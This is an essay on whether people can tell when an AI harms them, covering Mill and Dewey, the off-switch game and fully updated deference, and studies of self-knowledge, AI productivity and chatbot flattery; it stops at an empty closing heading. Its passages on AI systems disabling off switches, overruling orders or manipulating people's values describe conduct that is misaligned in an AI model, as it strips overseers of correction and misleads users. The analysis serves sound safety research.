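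Mill allowed exceptions. If someone starts to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn them, a bystander may pull them back, because the person crossing does not want to fall into the river. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848) he also doubted that uneducated people could judge an education, or that anyone could wisely sign a contract they could never leave. He trusted people's judgment of what they had experienced, especially what they were experiencing now, much more than their judgment of what they had yet to try. This limit is important if an AI's plans would take years to do any harm.

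The best-known version comes from the American philosopher John Dewey, in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927). The journalist Walter Lippmann thought modern societies were too complex for ordinary citizens to direct and wanted qualified experts to make the decisions. Dewey replied that the wearer of a shoe knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it.

Dewey also left the remedy to the shoemaker. Similarly, people might be able to say that an AI's plan was hurting them without being able to suggest a better plan or tell whether the AI's proposed fix would work.

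According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Political Philosophy*, Dewey thought that experts have their own biases and need correction from the people who live with their decisions. He also thought that experts who became a separate class would lose touch with people's needs, and so become worse at their work. Festenstein points out in *Does Dewey have an "epistemic argument" for democracy?* that this gives experts a reason to listen to the public only if they already want to understand its needs. An AI that did not care about those needs would have no such reason, although it might still study people to manage them.

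The person wearing a shoe can be wrong about whether it is harming them. People with nerve damage from diabetes sometimes develop a serious wound because they cannot feel a shoe rubbing. A brace can also pinch without harming the wearer overall, if it is straightening the foot.

### Three claims about harm

The shoe argument combines three claims:

- *The evidence claim*: a person has evidence about his or her own condition that others lack.
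- *The attitude claim*: a person's own attitude is part of what makes something a harm.
- *The entitlement claim*: a person is entitled to decide what happens to him or her, even when the decision is a mistake.

The evidence claim is most plausible for what a person feels now. Philosophers call the presumption that people are right about their own present states of mind *first-person authority*. If a man sincerely says that his knee hurts, other people normally believe him without proof. But he has no such authority on whether he has torn a ligament, whether the pain will be gone by Friday, or whether running will make the injury worse.

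It is unclear whether an AI could ever overrule a person about whether he is in pain. Suppose an AI examines a brain scan of a man who says he is in pain, and reports that he is not. Its developers had to learn which patterns of brain activity go with pain by asking people whether they were hurting. If the AI disagreed with most people, the obvious conclusion would be that the AI was faulty. But if it had agreed with a million sincere reports and disagreed with one, that one report might be wrong. A frightened dental patient, for example, might mistake the vibration of the drill for pain. People's authority about their own pain is therefore stronger for their reports in general than for any single report.

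The attitude claim is about what harm is, not about who knows of it. Suppose two people lose the same kind of job. One loved the work, and the other had been trying to find the courage to leave. The first has lost much more, because of what each of them wanted. The first person's love of the job is part of the reason that losing it was bad. A cough, by contrast, is only evidence of pneumonia, which would be there without the cough.

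English law offers an example of the entitlement claim. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, nobody may treat a person as unable to make a decision merely because the decision is unwise. An adult who can understand and weigh the relevant information may refuse a life-saving operation even if every surgeon in the country thinks, perhaps rightly, that refusing is a mistake.

### What makes something a harm

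Whether the attitude claim is true depends on what makes a life go well. Philosophers usually sort the answers into three groups:

| Theory of well-being | What a harm is | Does the person's attitude help to make it a harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | More pain or less pleasure | Yes, if pain is a feeling that the person dislikes |
| Desire theories | Getting less of what one wants | Yes |
| Objective-list theories | Losing something good in itself, such as health, knowledge or friendship | No |

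Desire theories support the attitude claim most directly, but they also weaken the evidence claim. Suppose a woman wants a faithful husband, and he has an affair that she never discovers. On a simple desire theory, she is worse off because she did not get what she wanted. Her own attitude makes the affair a harm, but her husband's friends know about it and she doesn't. Similarly, an AI could know that it had frustrated someone's wishes when that person did not.

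Under hedonism, by contrast, harms are hard to miss while they are happening, because a pain that nobody feels is not a pain. But because hedonism counts only what people experience, it is a poor guide when somebody else controls their experiences. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. A person using it would float in a tank and might believe that they were writing a great novel. Hedonism implies that this person is missing nothing. Many people disagree, and if they are right, the person in the tank could not tell that anything was missing.

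Many philosophers who accept a desire theory count only the desires that people would have if they were well informed and thinking clearly. Someone who wants a glass of water, not knowing that it contains poison, gains nothing by drinking it. The correction is reasonable, but it also helps those who want to overrule people. People have no first-person authority about what they would want if they were better informed, and an AI might predict that much better than they can.

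Objective-list theories reject the attitude claim. On these theories, keeping a child out of school harms the child, no matter how much the child would enjoy staying at home. On mixed theories, a friendship, for example, benefits a person only if they value it. These theories keep part of the attitude claim, and that part is enough for the claim.

Much of the case for objective theories rests on examples of people who have adapted their preferences to bad conditions. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, India, who did not consider themselves malnourished until a government programme reached their village. Their earlier lack of complaint was weak evidence that they were unharmed. Dewey also recognised that propaganda and a lack of power could damage people's habits of judgement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

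Adapting isn't always a mistake, though. A runner who loses a leg and comes to love coaching may be right that life is going well. And if officials may dismiss any preference as a product of bad conditions, they can ignore almost anyone. One fair test is what people want after they have learned about the alternatives, though it works only if nobody has manipulated what they learn. The women in Andhra Pradesh went on to demand clean water and electricity, so their later judgement counted against their earlier one.

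An AI might win approval more easily by changing people's standards than by meeting them. Christiano and colleagues worry that an AI could manipulate people into being very happy with a result instead of achieving a good one. As a defence, they suggest separating the person who judges a possible future from the people who live in it. If a person today, with honest information, judges a future in which everyone has learned to be content with very little, that contentment does not improve the score. They acknowledge that the judge may not want the same things as the people whose lives are being judged, which is a serious complication.

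### What general superiority would change

General superiority directly threatens the evidence claim. If working out how a person is doing counts as a field, then an AI that is better than people in every field is by definition better at it than the person. The AI might find a disease in a blood test before any symptoms appear, and remember how each of the person's last 40 late nights affected their mood the next day.

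The person could still supply information, as with the rainfall estimates, but the AI could treat their report as one more measurement and make the judgement itself. The more the AI could learn from blood tests, brain scans and past behaviour, the less the report would add.

The claim that people's attitudes determine what harms them does not fail just because an AI knows more. If the AI realises before a man does that he hates his job, his hatred is still what makes the job bad for him. An opponent of human judgement must also argue either that attitudes do not determine harm, as objective theories hold, or that the AI knows people's attitudes better than they do. The second claim is harder to defend for attitudes that do not exist yet. Someone who has never thought about moving to another city may have no preference until they consider it. An AI may correctly predict their decision, but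 the prediction is correct only because they go on to make that decision.

To defeat the entitlement claim, an opponent needs the moral premise that whoever knows best may decide. Few people accept this about human experts. Understanding investments doesn't give someone the right to control a neighbour's savings. However, an AI that nearly always interfered rightly would weaken Mill's defence of the entitlement, which rests partly on the claim that outsiders tend to interfere wrongly. His other main reason, that people develop by choosing for themselves, does not depend on their choosing well.

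The evidence claim is still the one people need most when judging an AI's work, because a person may be fully entitled to refuse an AI's plan and yet have no idea whether the plan is harmful.

### Harms that people cannot see

Research on AI safety has its own version of the shoe argument. In 2021, Paul Christiano, who helped devise the example of the diamond and the tampered camera, considered what would happen if an AI used things people had no concepts for, such as machines too small to notice. He tentatively concluded that events people cannot understand are a problem only if they have consequences people do understand.

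Suppose that tiny machines in a woman's brain slightly alter the timing of her neurons' firing without her knowledge. If their purpose is to make her devote her life to producing paperclips, they must eventually affect something she would recognise as important. An AI that put them there for this purpose must have some idea of what they will lead to, and so must an AI capable of stopping them. If such an AI answered questions honestly, people could find out that apparently random events in her brain were all pushing her towards paperclips. They would not need to know how the machines worked, just as the wearer of a shoe does not need to know how to sew one.

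The argument depends on getting honest answers from the AI before it is too late. Without the AI's help, people notice much less. Christiano and colleagues point out that a day from now, people could tell that they had eaten and that nobody had shot them, but not necessarily that "everything is going well". A clever talker might have manipulated them into a view they would not really endorse, or a virus might have begun to change their long-term values with few observable effects.

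Christiano and colleagues therefore concentrate on questions that people already understand and that have clear answers. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a random number, and he says 7 because tiny machines influenced his brain. Christiano and colleagues would accept "chance" as the explanation, since Alice expected nothing more. But if she asks him for the capital of France, and he says Paris because a machine has replaced part of his brain and produces the answer, it would be plainly false to say that he remembered it from school. An honest AI should not give that explanation, even if Alice could not follow the true one.

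Questions such as whether people are alive and healthy might be enough to keep people safe while they work out what they want in the long run, because if the answer is unclear, something is already wrong. But these questions would not reveal manipulation that works through ordinary events.

In one example, a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain more paperclips chooses a ten-second advertisement to show a particular person. Five years later, the person decides that paperclips are wonderful and spends their time making them. Nobody forced them, and they can look back over their reasoning and find nothing wrong with it. If they are the judge of how their life went, the advertisement did them no harm.

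Christiano and colleagues suggest averaging the person's later opinions over all the futures that looked equally good to them before they saw the advertisement. This remedy does not require anyone to recognise the manipulation. The person could have watched many other advertisements, and beforehand they had no strong preference between them. In nearly all the resulting futures, the person thinks that devoting their life to paperclips would be a bad idea.

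Suppose there are 1,000 such advertisements, and only one makes the person enthusiastic about paperclips. An AI that relied on the person's opinion after that advertisement would conclude that paperclips were a good use of their life. An AI that averaged over all 1,000 futures would find 999 opinions against and one in favour, so showing the special advertisement would gain it almost nothing. Averaging need not rule out every change of values. Suppose someone knowingly chooses to study medicine, and it changes what they care about. The futures in which they didn't study medicine looked worse to them from the start, so those futures do not belong in the average.

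Christiano and colleagues say that finding out whether the remedy is viable will take much more work, and they describe several difficulties. The protecting AI has to work out what would have happened in futures that never occur. That is fairly easy when it is choosing between its own actions, because it has to compare them anyway. It is much harder when someone else, such as the marketer, is choosing. The marketer might also foresee effects that the protecting AI can't. Christiano and colleagues hope that the AI could then reason in general terms about what such an opponent would try.

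The average can also mislead the AI when the good future is the unusual one. Suppose that people can think clearly only in ordinary air, and that slightly different air would slowly drive them mad without anyone noticing. Most possible mixtures of air differ from ordinary air, so most of the futures in the average would contain mad people, and the AI would conclude that their opinions were right. Christiano and colleagues would let the AI give more weight to conditions like those people have always lived in. They would not let it favour whatever would happen by default, because a manipulator might have arranged the default.

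The average can also discount ordinary learning. If only one book in 1,000 would persuade a person that some common practice was cruel, the average would give that insight as little weight as the effect of the marketer's advertisement. The average offers no protection if manipulation is common. If the marketer had designed all 1,000 advertisements, the person might become enthusiastic about paperclips in nearly every future. Christiano and colleagues assume that subtle manipulation is rare unless someone selects for it, which is less reassuring if the AI doing the selecting also controls most of what people see.

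The person cannot carry out this check alone, because the AI has to describe the possible futures and predict what the person would think in each. The standard is still human judgement, but an AI that lied about its predictions could make almost any plan pass.

### The off-switch game

In 1951 Alan Turing suggested that people might keep control of intelligent machines by turning off the power at strategic moments. But a machine with almost any fixed goal has a reason to prevent this, because being switched off would stop it from achieving that goal, even one as simple as fetching coffee. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when an AI would have a reason to let a person switch it off. Their answer relies on a version of the evidence claim.

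In the game, an AI is considering an action that is worth *U* to a person. *U* is positive if the action helps the person and negative if it harms them. The AI wants whatever is best for the person, but it knows only how likely each value of *U* is. It can take the action at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the AI off.

A person who knows *U* and never makes a mistake will allow the action when *U* is positive and stop it when *U* is negative. Waiting for that person's decision is then worth the average of max(*U*, 0). Without waiting, the AI can expect at most the larger of 0 and the average of *U*.

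Suppose *U* is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Acting at once is worth 0 on average, and so is switching off. If the AI defers to the person, half of its proposals go ahead. Those are worth 0.80 on average, so deferring gains 0.40. If the standard deviation is only 0.1, the gain is 0.04. An AI that is less uncertain about what is good for the person has less to gain by deferring.

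The gain exists only because the person's choice depends on *U*. If lightning triggered the switch, it would stop good and bad actions equally often, and the AI would learn nothing from being switched off.

People do make mistakes, and these matter more when the AI has a good reason to expect that its action will help. Suppose the person decides wrongly with probability *e*, whatever is at stake. Waiting is then worth

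(1 − *e*) × average of max(*U*, 0) + *e* × average of min(*U*, 0)

With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, this is 0.698(1 − *e*) − 0.198*e*. Acting at once is worth 0.5, so deferring stops paying once the person errs more than about 22 percent of the time. The table shows how the limit changes if the mean stays at 0.5 but the AI is more or less uncertain:

| Standard deviation of *U* | Gain from deferring to a person who never errs | Error rate above which deferring does not pay |
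|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.57 | 35% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 7% |
| 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.4% |

A person who is wrong one time in ten is therefore well worth asking if the standard deviation is 1, but not if it is 0.5. At 0.5, the AI has learned enough to do better without the person, even though the person's judgment is no worse than before.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving model of human error, in which people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. The probability that the person allows an action is

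1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/*β*))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *β* measures how error-prone the person is. If *β* is 1, the person wrongly allows an action worth −3 about 5 percent of the time, and one worth −0.1 about 48 percent of the time. With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, deferring stops being worthwhile when *β* reaches 1, at which point the person is wrong about 31 percent of the time. This limit is higher than 22 percent because fewer of the mistakes are serious.

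They also prove a general formula for the gain when *U* is normally distributed with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*:

gain = *σ*²*s* − |*μ*|*c*

The term *s* is the average rate at which the person's chance of allowing an action rises with *U*, and *c* is the chance that the person overrules what the AI would otherwise have done. If the person never errs, *μ* is 0.5 and *σ* is 1, then *s* is 0.352 and *c* is 0.309, which gives the gain of 0.20 in the table. The first part of the formula is what the AI gains because the person's choices respond to what is good for them. The second part is what the AI would lose if the person overruled it equally often but at random.

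If the AI is certain of *U*, it has a reason to defer only to someone who never makes a mistake. This may sometimes be the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool. The car knows quite well what it should do, and the toddler does not, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. But an AI that is better than people in every field might see every adult the way the car sees the toddler.

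Designers could make the AI defer more often by making it less certain, but it would be less useful if it were more uncertain than the evidence justified. If they made it too confident, though, it would be hard to correct.

The model assumes that the evidence claim is true. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes *U* as "unknown to R but known to H", where R is the robot and H is the human. That is reasonable if *U* is how much a massage hurts, but not if the action is to show someone the paperclip advertisement. Most of *U* then depends on what happens over many years, and a person who saw only a pleasant advertisement would allow it every time.

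### When the AI has nothing left to learn

A person can also give an AI orders and let it work out from them what the person wants. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves that always obeying is best for the person only if the person never gives a wrong order. If the person makes mistakes, an AI that acts on the preferences it has worked out does better on average than one that follows every order.

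In the simulations, the AI chose from ten actions in each round. It became less obedient as it learned, until it followed orders only when they were best for the person. People who made more mistakes had more to gain from disobedience in the end, but the AI took longer to learn what those people wanted.

These results assume that the AI has the right model of the person. Milli and colleagues found that an AI disobeyed too often when its model left out something the person cared about. For example, a woman might tell her car to take a slower and bumpier road because the faster one passes the place where her son died. If the car's model includes only speed, cost and comfort, no plausible set of preferences would make her order sensible. The car would treat the order as a mistake and overrule her, even though she knows more than it does about her reasons.

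Adding irrelevant features to the model made the AI more obedient. Milli and colleagues conclude that AI systems should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make sure the systems err on the side of obedience.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, objects that uncertainty cannot keep an AI deferential permanently. This is known as the problem of *fully updated deference*. An AI that defers because people know something it does not could observe them until it has learned all it can, and then it would have no further reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it may have a reason to avoid being switched off now, so that it can finish learning and then act.

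Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed part of this problem. In their game, the AI can learn about *U* only from the person's decision. They acknowledge that an AI with other sources of information might disable its off switch, use those sources, and then decide for itself whether to act.

The objection matters mainly because the AI might stop deferring without having learned what is good for people. If it always learned this first, switching it off after it stopped deferring would be a mistake. But it can learn the truth only if its designers included the truth among the possibilities. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that intends to cover the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour and open to learning more about it, but has never considered that people might not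 want the paperclips.

Defenders of the approach reply that this is an error in the AI's starting assumptions, and that such an error would cause trouble in most other designs too. They also doubt that a real AI would ever learn everything, so they expect it to keep some reason to defer. The first reply is fair, but people want an off switch largely in case they have made that kind of error. The second is weak because, as the table above shows, a little remaining uncertainty justifies deferring only to people who are almost never wrong.

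Under the attitude claim, the AI could still have a reason to defer however much it learned. Suppose the AI is certain that an action is worth 0.5, and the person, if asked, would wrongly stop it 10 percent of the time. Asking then loses 0.05 on average. If this person values making their own choices enough that being asked is worth more than 0.05 to them, an AI acting in their best interest should still ask. But if the action were worth 100, asking would lose 10 on average, and the AI might conclude that the person's wish to choose was not worth that much.

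The entitlement claim rules out that calculation. Someone who accepts the claim wants the switch to work even when the AI is certain, and correct, that pressing it would be a mistake.

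## Are people good judges of harm to themselves? The evidence

An off switch is most useful to someone who can tell when something has gone wrong. Psychologists have tested how well people know their own condition, and the results depend heavily on what people are judging. Someone with a toothache, for example, is almost certainly right that it hurts but may point to the wrong tooth.

### What a person feels now

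Nobody can compare a report of pain with the pain itself, so researchers check whether reports change when the cause of the pain does. *Inferring pain experience in infants using quantitative whole-brain functional MRI signatures* describes an experiment in which ten adults rated pinpricks of different strengths. Their ratings rose with the strength of the pinprick, with a correlation of 0.89. Comparing one person with another was harder, because all ten found a particular pinprick mildly painful but gave it ratings from 0.1 to 2.9.

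Those people may have felt different amounts of pain, or they may have used the scale differently. To find out, Hoeppli, Nahman-Averbuch and colleagues scanned the brains of 101 people (*Dissociation between individual differences in self-reported pain intensity*, 2022). Brain activity changed when a stimulus became slightly stronger, but the scans showed no difference between people who gave high ratings and people who gave low ones. Reports are therefore good evidence of whether one person's pain is getting worse, but weaker evidence of which of two people is suffering more.

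Scans are better at telling pain from other states. The neurologic pain signature, a pattern of brain activity, distinguished pain from harmless warmth, the expectation of pain and upsetting pictures in 90 to 100 percent of the people tested, according to *Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation*. It also followed reported pain more closely than it followed the stimulus. But researchers built the signature from people's ratings, and it misses some changes. When participants deliberately imagined that heat was more or less painful than it was, their ratings changed and the signature did not. Activity elsewhere in the brain did change, which is some evidence that participants were not just saying what the researchers hoped to hear.

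The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that people know their present experience nearly as well as they think. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), he points out that most people believe they see a wide scene clearly, but if they look straight ahead while someone moves a playing card in from the side, they can't name the card until it is almost in front of them. He also describes his wife telling him that he seems angry about doing the dishes. He looks inward and sincerely denies it, but she may still be right.

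One reply is that people in the card test are wrong about what they can see, not about how things seem to them. That reply doesn't apply to Schwitzgebel's anger over the dishes. He recognises that severe pain is a favourable case for self-knowledge, but many harms feel more like his anger. Someone could be mildly lonely or worried for months before recognising it.

People are also less reliable about pain once it is over. *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) reports a trial of 682 patients, some of whom were randomly chosen to have the instrument left in place for up to three extra minutes at the end, which was uncomfortable but not very painful. Those patients remembered the procedure as less unpleasant, rating it 4.4 out of 10 compared with 4.9 for the others. An AI could therefore get better ratings for a painful treatment by adding mild discomfort to the end.

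### What caused the feeling

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe a stall where 52 shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but none gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position could have mattered, nearly all the shoppers said no.

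The shopper study is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it looks, because each shopper chose only once and an effect of position shows up only over many choices. A shopper may even have been right about her immediate reason, if the last pair she handled did seem softer. Nisbett and Wilson's better evidence is that outsiders who were only given a description of an experiment guessed the causes of the participants' behaviour about as well as the participants did. If the participants had been able to observe those causes in themselves, they should have done better, so they seem to have relied on the same common sense as everyone else.

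Common sense is enough when the cause of a harm is obvious, as when someone touches a hot pan. It helps much less when a man has slept badly since he began talking to a chatbot every evening. He knows he is tired, but he could as easily blame his coffee or his job.

### What the person will feel later

To approve or reject an AI's plan in advance, people have to predict how it would make them feel. Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, studied this with assistant professors at the University of Texas, who either receive a permanent post, called tenure, or have to leave. Some predicted how happy they would be in the first few years after the decision. Others had already had the decision and reported how happy they were, on a scale from 1 to 7:

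| | Received tenure | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted happiness | 5.9 | 3.4 |
| Reported happiness | 5.2 | 4.7 |

The professors predicted a difference of 2.5 points, but the reported difference was 0.5. In *Accuracy and Artifact*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argued that much of this gap comes from how such studies word their questions, because people predict how they will feel about the event but later report how they feel in general. When the researchers asked about the event both times, people's predictions were much more accurate.

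Even on the original figures, people were right about which outcome was worse. That is enough for the off-switch game when an action has only good effects or only bad ones, because the person only has to know whether its value is above zero. Exaggeration matters when a plan has both good and bad effects. Suppose a woman would gain 2 points of happiness from a shorter commute if she moved to another town, and lose 1 from seeing her friends less. If she overestimates the loss threefold, she expects to end up 1 point worse off and rejects a move that would have left her 1 point better off.

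### Whether machines can already predict people better

A machine might make better predictions than the woman does. The best-known early evidence comes from *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015), in which Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell trained a program to predict 86,220 people's answers to a personality questionnaire from their Facebook likes. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the answers, compared with 0.49 for a friend's judgements. The program's personality scores also predicted four of 13 other measures, including drug use, better than people's own answers did.

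More recent work uses language models as *digital twins* to predict how a particular person would answer questions. The usual score is the model's accuracy divided by how often people repeat their own answers when they retake the same survey, which they did about two weeks later in the best-known study. A score of 1 means that the model predicts people's answers as well as their own earlier answers do. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that models given a long interview with the person and some of their survey answers scored 0.86 on a general social survey and 0.66 on games that involve money.

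A model given only demographic facts about each person scored 0.74 on the same survey. The personal information therefore closed less than half of the gap between demographics and people's own consistency. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly warns that a model can have a low average error by predicting what people in general would say. Its text-based personality predictions mostly stayed close to such averages, though GPT-4, now an old model, was a partial exception.

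In another set of tests, with 2,058 Americans, digital twins predicted 71.7 percent of answers correctly. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) puts this at about 87.7 percent of the human benchmark, which implies that people repeated their own answers about 82 percent of the time. The twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects the researchers looked for. In one task from the same data, people said whether they would buy products at given prices. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) raised a small model's accuracy on this task from 57 to 62 percent by selecting the relevant parts of each person's earlier answers.

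These models were worse at predicting people's answers than the people themselves were. Stronger models would probably do better, but this kind of test could never show that a machine knows someone better than they know themselves. If a woman wrongly says twice that she is not lonely, the test scores her as perfectly accurate, and a model that correctly classified her as lonely would lose marks. Showing that the model was right would require other evidence, such as the 2015 study's comparison with drug use.

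People's sense that they are hard to predict is not much evidence either way. *Do People Believe They Are Less Predictable Than Others?* reports three replications in which people rated themselves as less predictable than other people, though the effect was smaller than in the original experiment. The effect mostly disappeared when the same participants rated both themselves and somebody else. People also might not notice where their own digital twin goes wrong, because they have trouble predicting how twins behave. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes a survey in which respondents predicted the results of five experiments less accurately for digital twins than for humans.

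### Effects on ability and work

Friends sometimes know a person's abilities better than the person does. In *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), the psychologist Simine Vazire compared 165 students' ratings of themselves with ratings by friends and strangers, and checked them all against tests and observed behaviour. Students were the best judges of their own anxiety and self-esteem, while friends were better judges of their intelligence and creativity.

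Vazire has since lost confidence in the study. In *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, she says that she ran many more analyses than she reported, chose the results that made the contrast most striking, and worked out the explanation after seeing them.

Other researchers have found something similar for particular abilities. In *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity*, Neubauer, Pribil and colleagues (2018) tested 233 students aged 14 and 215 aged 18, and asked them to rate themselves and their classmates. Self-ratings and classmates' ratings were both valid for numerical ability and creativity, but among the 14-year-olds only classmates' ratings were valid for verbal ability. *Believing in one's abilities* reviews several such studies, in which people usually knew more than others did about how well they handled feelings and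 relationships. These findings suggest a friend could notice some kinds of decline before the person does, but none of the studies followed anyone through a decline.

Judging how a tool affects one's work is harder still, because it means imagining the same work without the tool. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut the time by 24 percent, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20 percent, but it had actually increased the time by 19 percent.

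Economics experts who had not done the work predicted savings of 39 percent, and machine learning experts who had not done it predicted 38 percent. The programmers were somewhat closer to the truth, so they learned something from the experience, but they still estimated a saving when there was a loss.

That result applies to the AI of early 2025. METR began a second experiment that August, and Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why they distrust its results. Many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who took part held back some tasks for the same reason, so the data probably leave out the work where AI helped most.

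Among ten programmers from the first trial, METR (2026) estimated that AI now cut task time by 18 percent, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For 47 programmers new to the study, it estimated a 4 percent reduction. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR takes these data as a sign that newer models do speed programmers up. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot in which people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

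Programmers who feel faster with current AI are therefore probably right, but they may exaggerate how much faster they are. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in the value of their work. Seven people estimated at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

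### Changes in beliefs and values

People who change their opinion may not remember that they used to hold a different one. Goethals and Reckman (1973), in *The Perception of Consistency in Attitudes*, asked high-school students what they thought of busing, the policy of taking pupils to schools in other areas to reduce segregation. The students later discussed it in groups that included a persuasive speaker who was secretly working with the researchers. Many changed their minds. When the researchers asked them to recall their first answers, they remembered opinions close to their new ones.

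Something similar may happen when people talk to AI. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic-led study, examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. One model removed irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest for the risk that a user would adopt false beliefs, hand over moral judgements, or hand over personal decisions. More than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a person's, although the scale had only four levels.

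Severe risks were rare. The most common was a severe risk of false beliefs, in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. The model also looked for signs that the harm had happened:

| | User adopted a false belief | User acted against their own values |
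|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations | 0.048% | 0.018% |
| Typical case | Claude confirmed a conspiracy theory and the user acted on it | User sent a personal message that Claude had written |
| Usual reaction | Continued belief | Regret |
| User ratings | Better than average | Much worse than average |

Some users in the first group ended relationships or lost money, and most of them kept believing. Users in the second group often realised almost at once that the message had been a mistake, and one complaint was "it wasn't me".

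The contrast fits the idea that people notice a bad result sooner than a false belief, but the study's method partly creates the contrast. The model used regret as one sign that a user had acted against their own values. The study was therefore unlikely to count such a message if the user felt fine about sending it, so the figures can't show how often people notice this kind of harm.

The study also missed anything users did not mention in the same conversation. Neither column would include a man who sent a message, lost a friend and never told Claude, or a woman who stopped believing in a conspiracy a week later. Sharma and colleagues found no case in this sample where a user's moral judgement had clearly shifted away from their own values. They do not find this reassuring, because people can take years to notice that they have lost themselves in a relationship.

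User approval did not help identify the risky conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of positive ratings than average, for all three kinds of risk. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real quarrel from their lives with a chatbot. One version told them they had behaved reasonably, and the other told them they had not. Compared with users of the critical version, users of the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends, and rated the chatbot's answers 9 percent higher. Both groups called their version "objective"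 or "fair" about equally often.

The critical version had instructions to treat the user's actions as unjustified, so unfair criticism, rather than flattery, may explain some of the difference. Also, no one knew who had been right in the real quarrels. A companion experiment with 804 people used written stories in which most readers had blamed the narrator, and it found larger effects.

A task with a measurable result avoids that problem. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, asked 24 students to fix faulty machine-learning programs with the help of two chatbots. One chatbot corrected the students' misconceptions and the other agreed with them. The students did significantly worse with the agreeable one, yet they rated the two equally helpful and reliable, and 71 percent said they noticed no difference.

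Flattery does not always make people like a chatbot more or change their opinions. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave 200 people one of four versions of a chatbot for discussions of public policy. In a separate test, in which users pressed the chatbot to accept wrong answers, the most accurate version was right 82 percent of the time, the ordinary one 60 percent and the most flattering one 9 percent. People found the accurate version less satisfying than the others, but they liked the flattering ones no better than the ordinary one. The versions did not differ detectably in how often people changed their opinions. The ordinary chatbot was already quite agreeable, which may be why extra flattery did not make people like it more.

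Flattery from AI may also change what people expect from one another. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people who had used a neutral chatbot felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points. For people who had used a flattering chatbot, the difference was only 0.13 points, and they became less satisfied with their human contacts over time. They might easily have concluded that their friends had become less understanding. When people could choose between flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6 percent chose the flattering one.

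### Harms that only a comparison reveals

People are good at noticing harm that hurts immediately and has an obvious source. They are much worse at noticing harm when that requires a comparison they can't make, such as between their work with AI and the same work without it. In METR's trial and most of the flattery experiments, researchers found the effect by comparing groups or conditions, but few of the people affected seem to have noticed it. Likewise, it took records of more than a thousand examinations to show that the Polish doctors' detection rates had fallen.

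Slow harms are hard to notice for a similar reason. Suppose a man's mood, on a scale from 0 to 10, has a day-to-day standard deviation of 1.5, and something lowers it by 0.01 points a day. He can't feel a change of 0.01. If he writes down his mood every evening, the averages for the first and sixth months will differ by about 1.5 points, nearly four standard errors, and the decline will be plain. But if his standards fall just as fast, so that he calls a 5 a 7 by the time his mood has dropped from 7 to 5 over 200 days, the diary will show no decline.

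### An AI that tries to hide the harm

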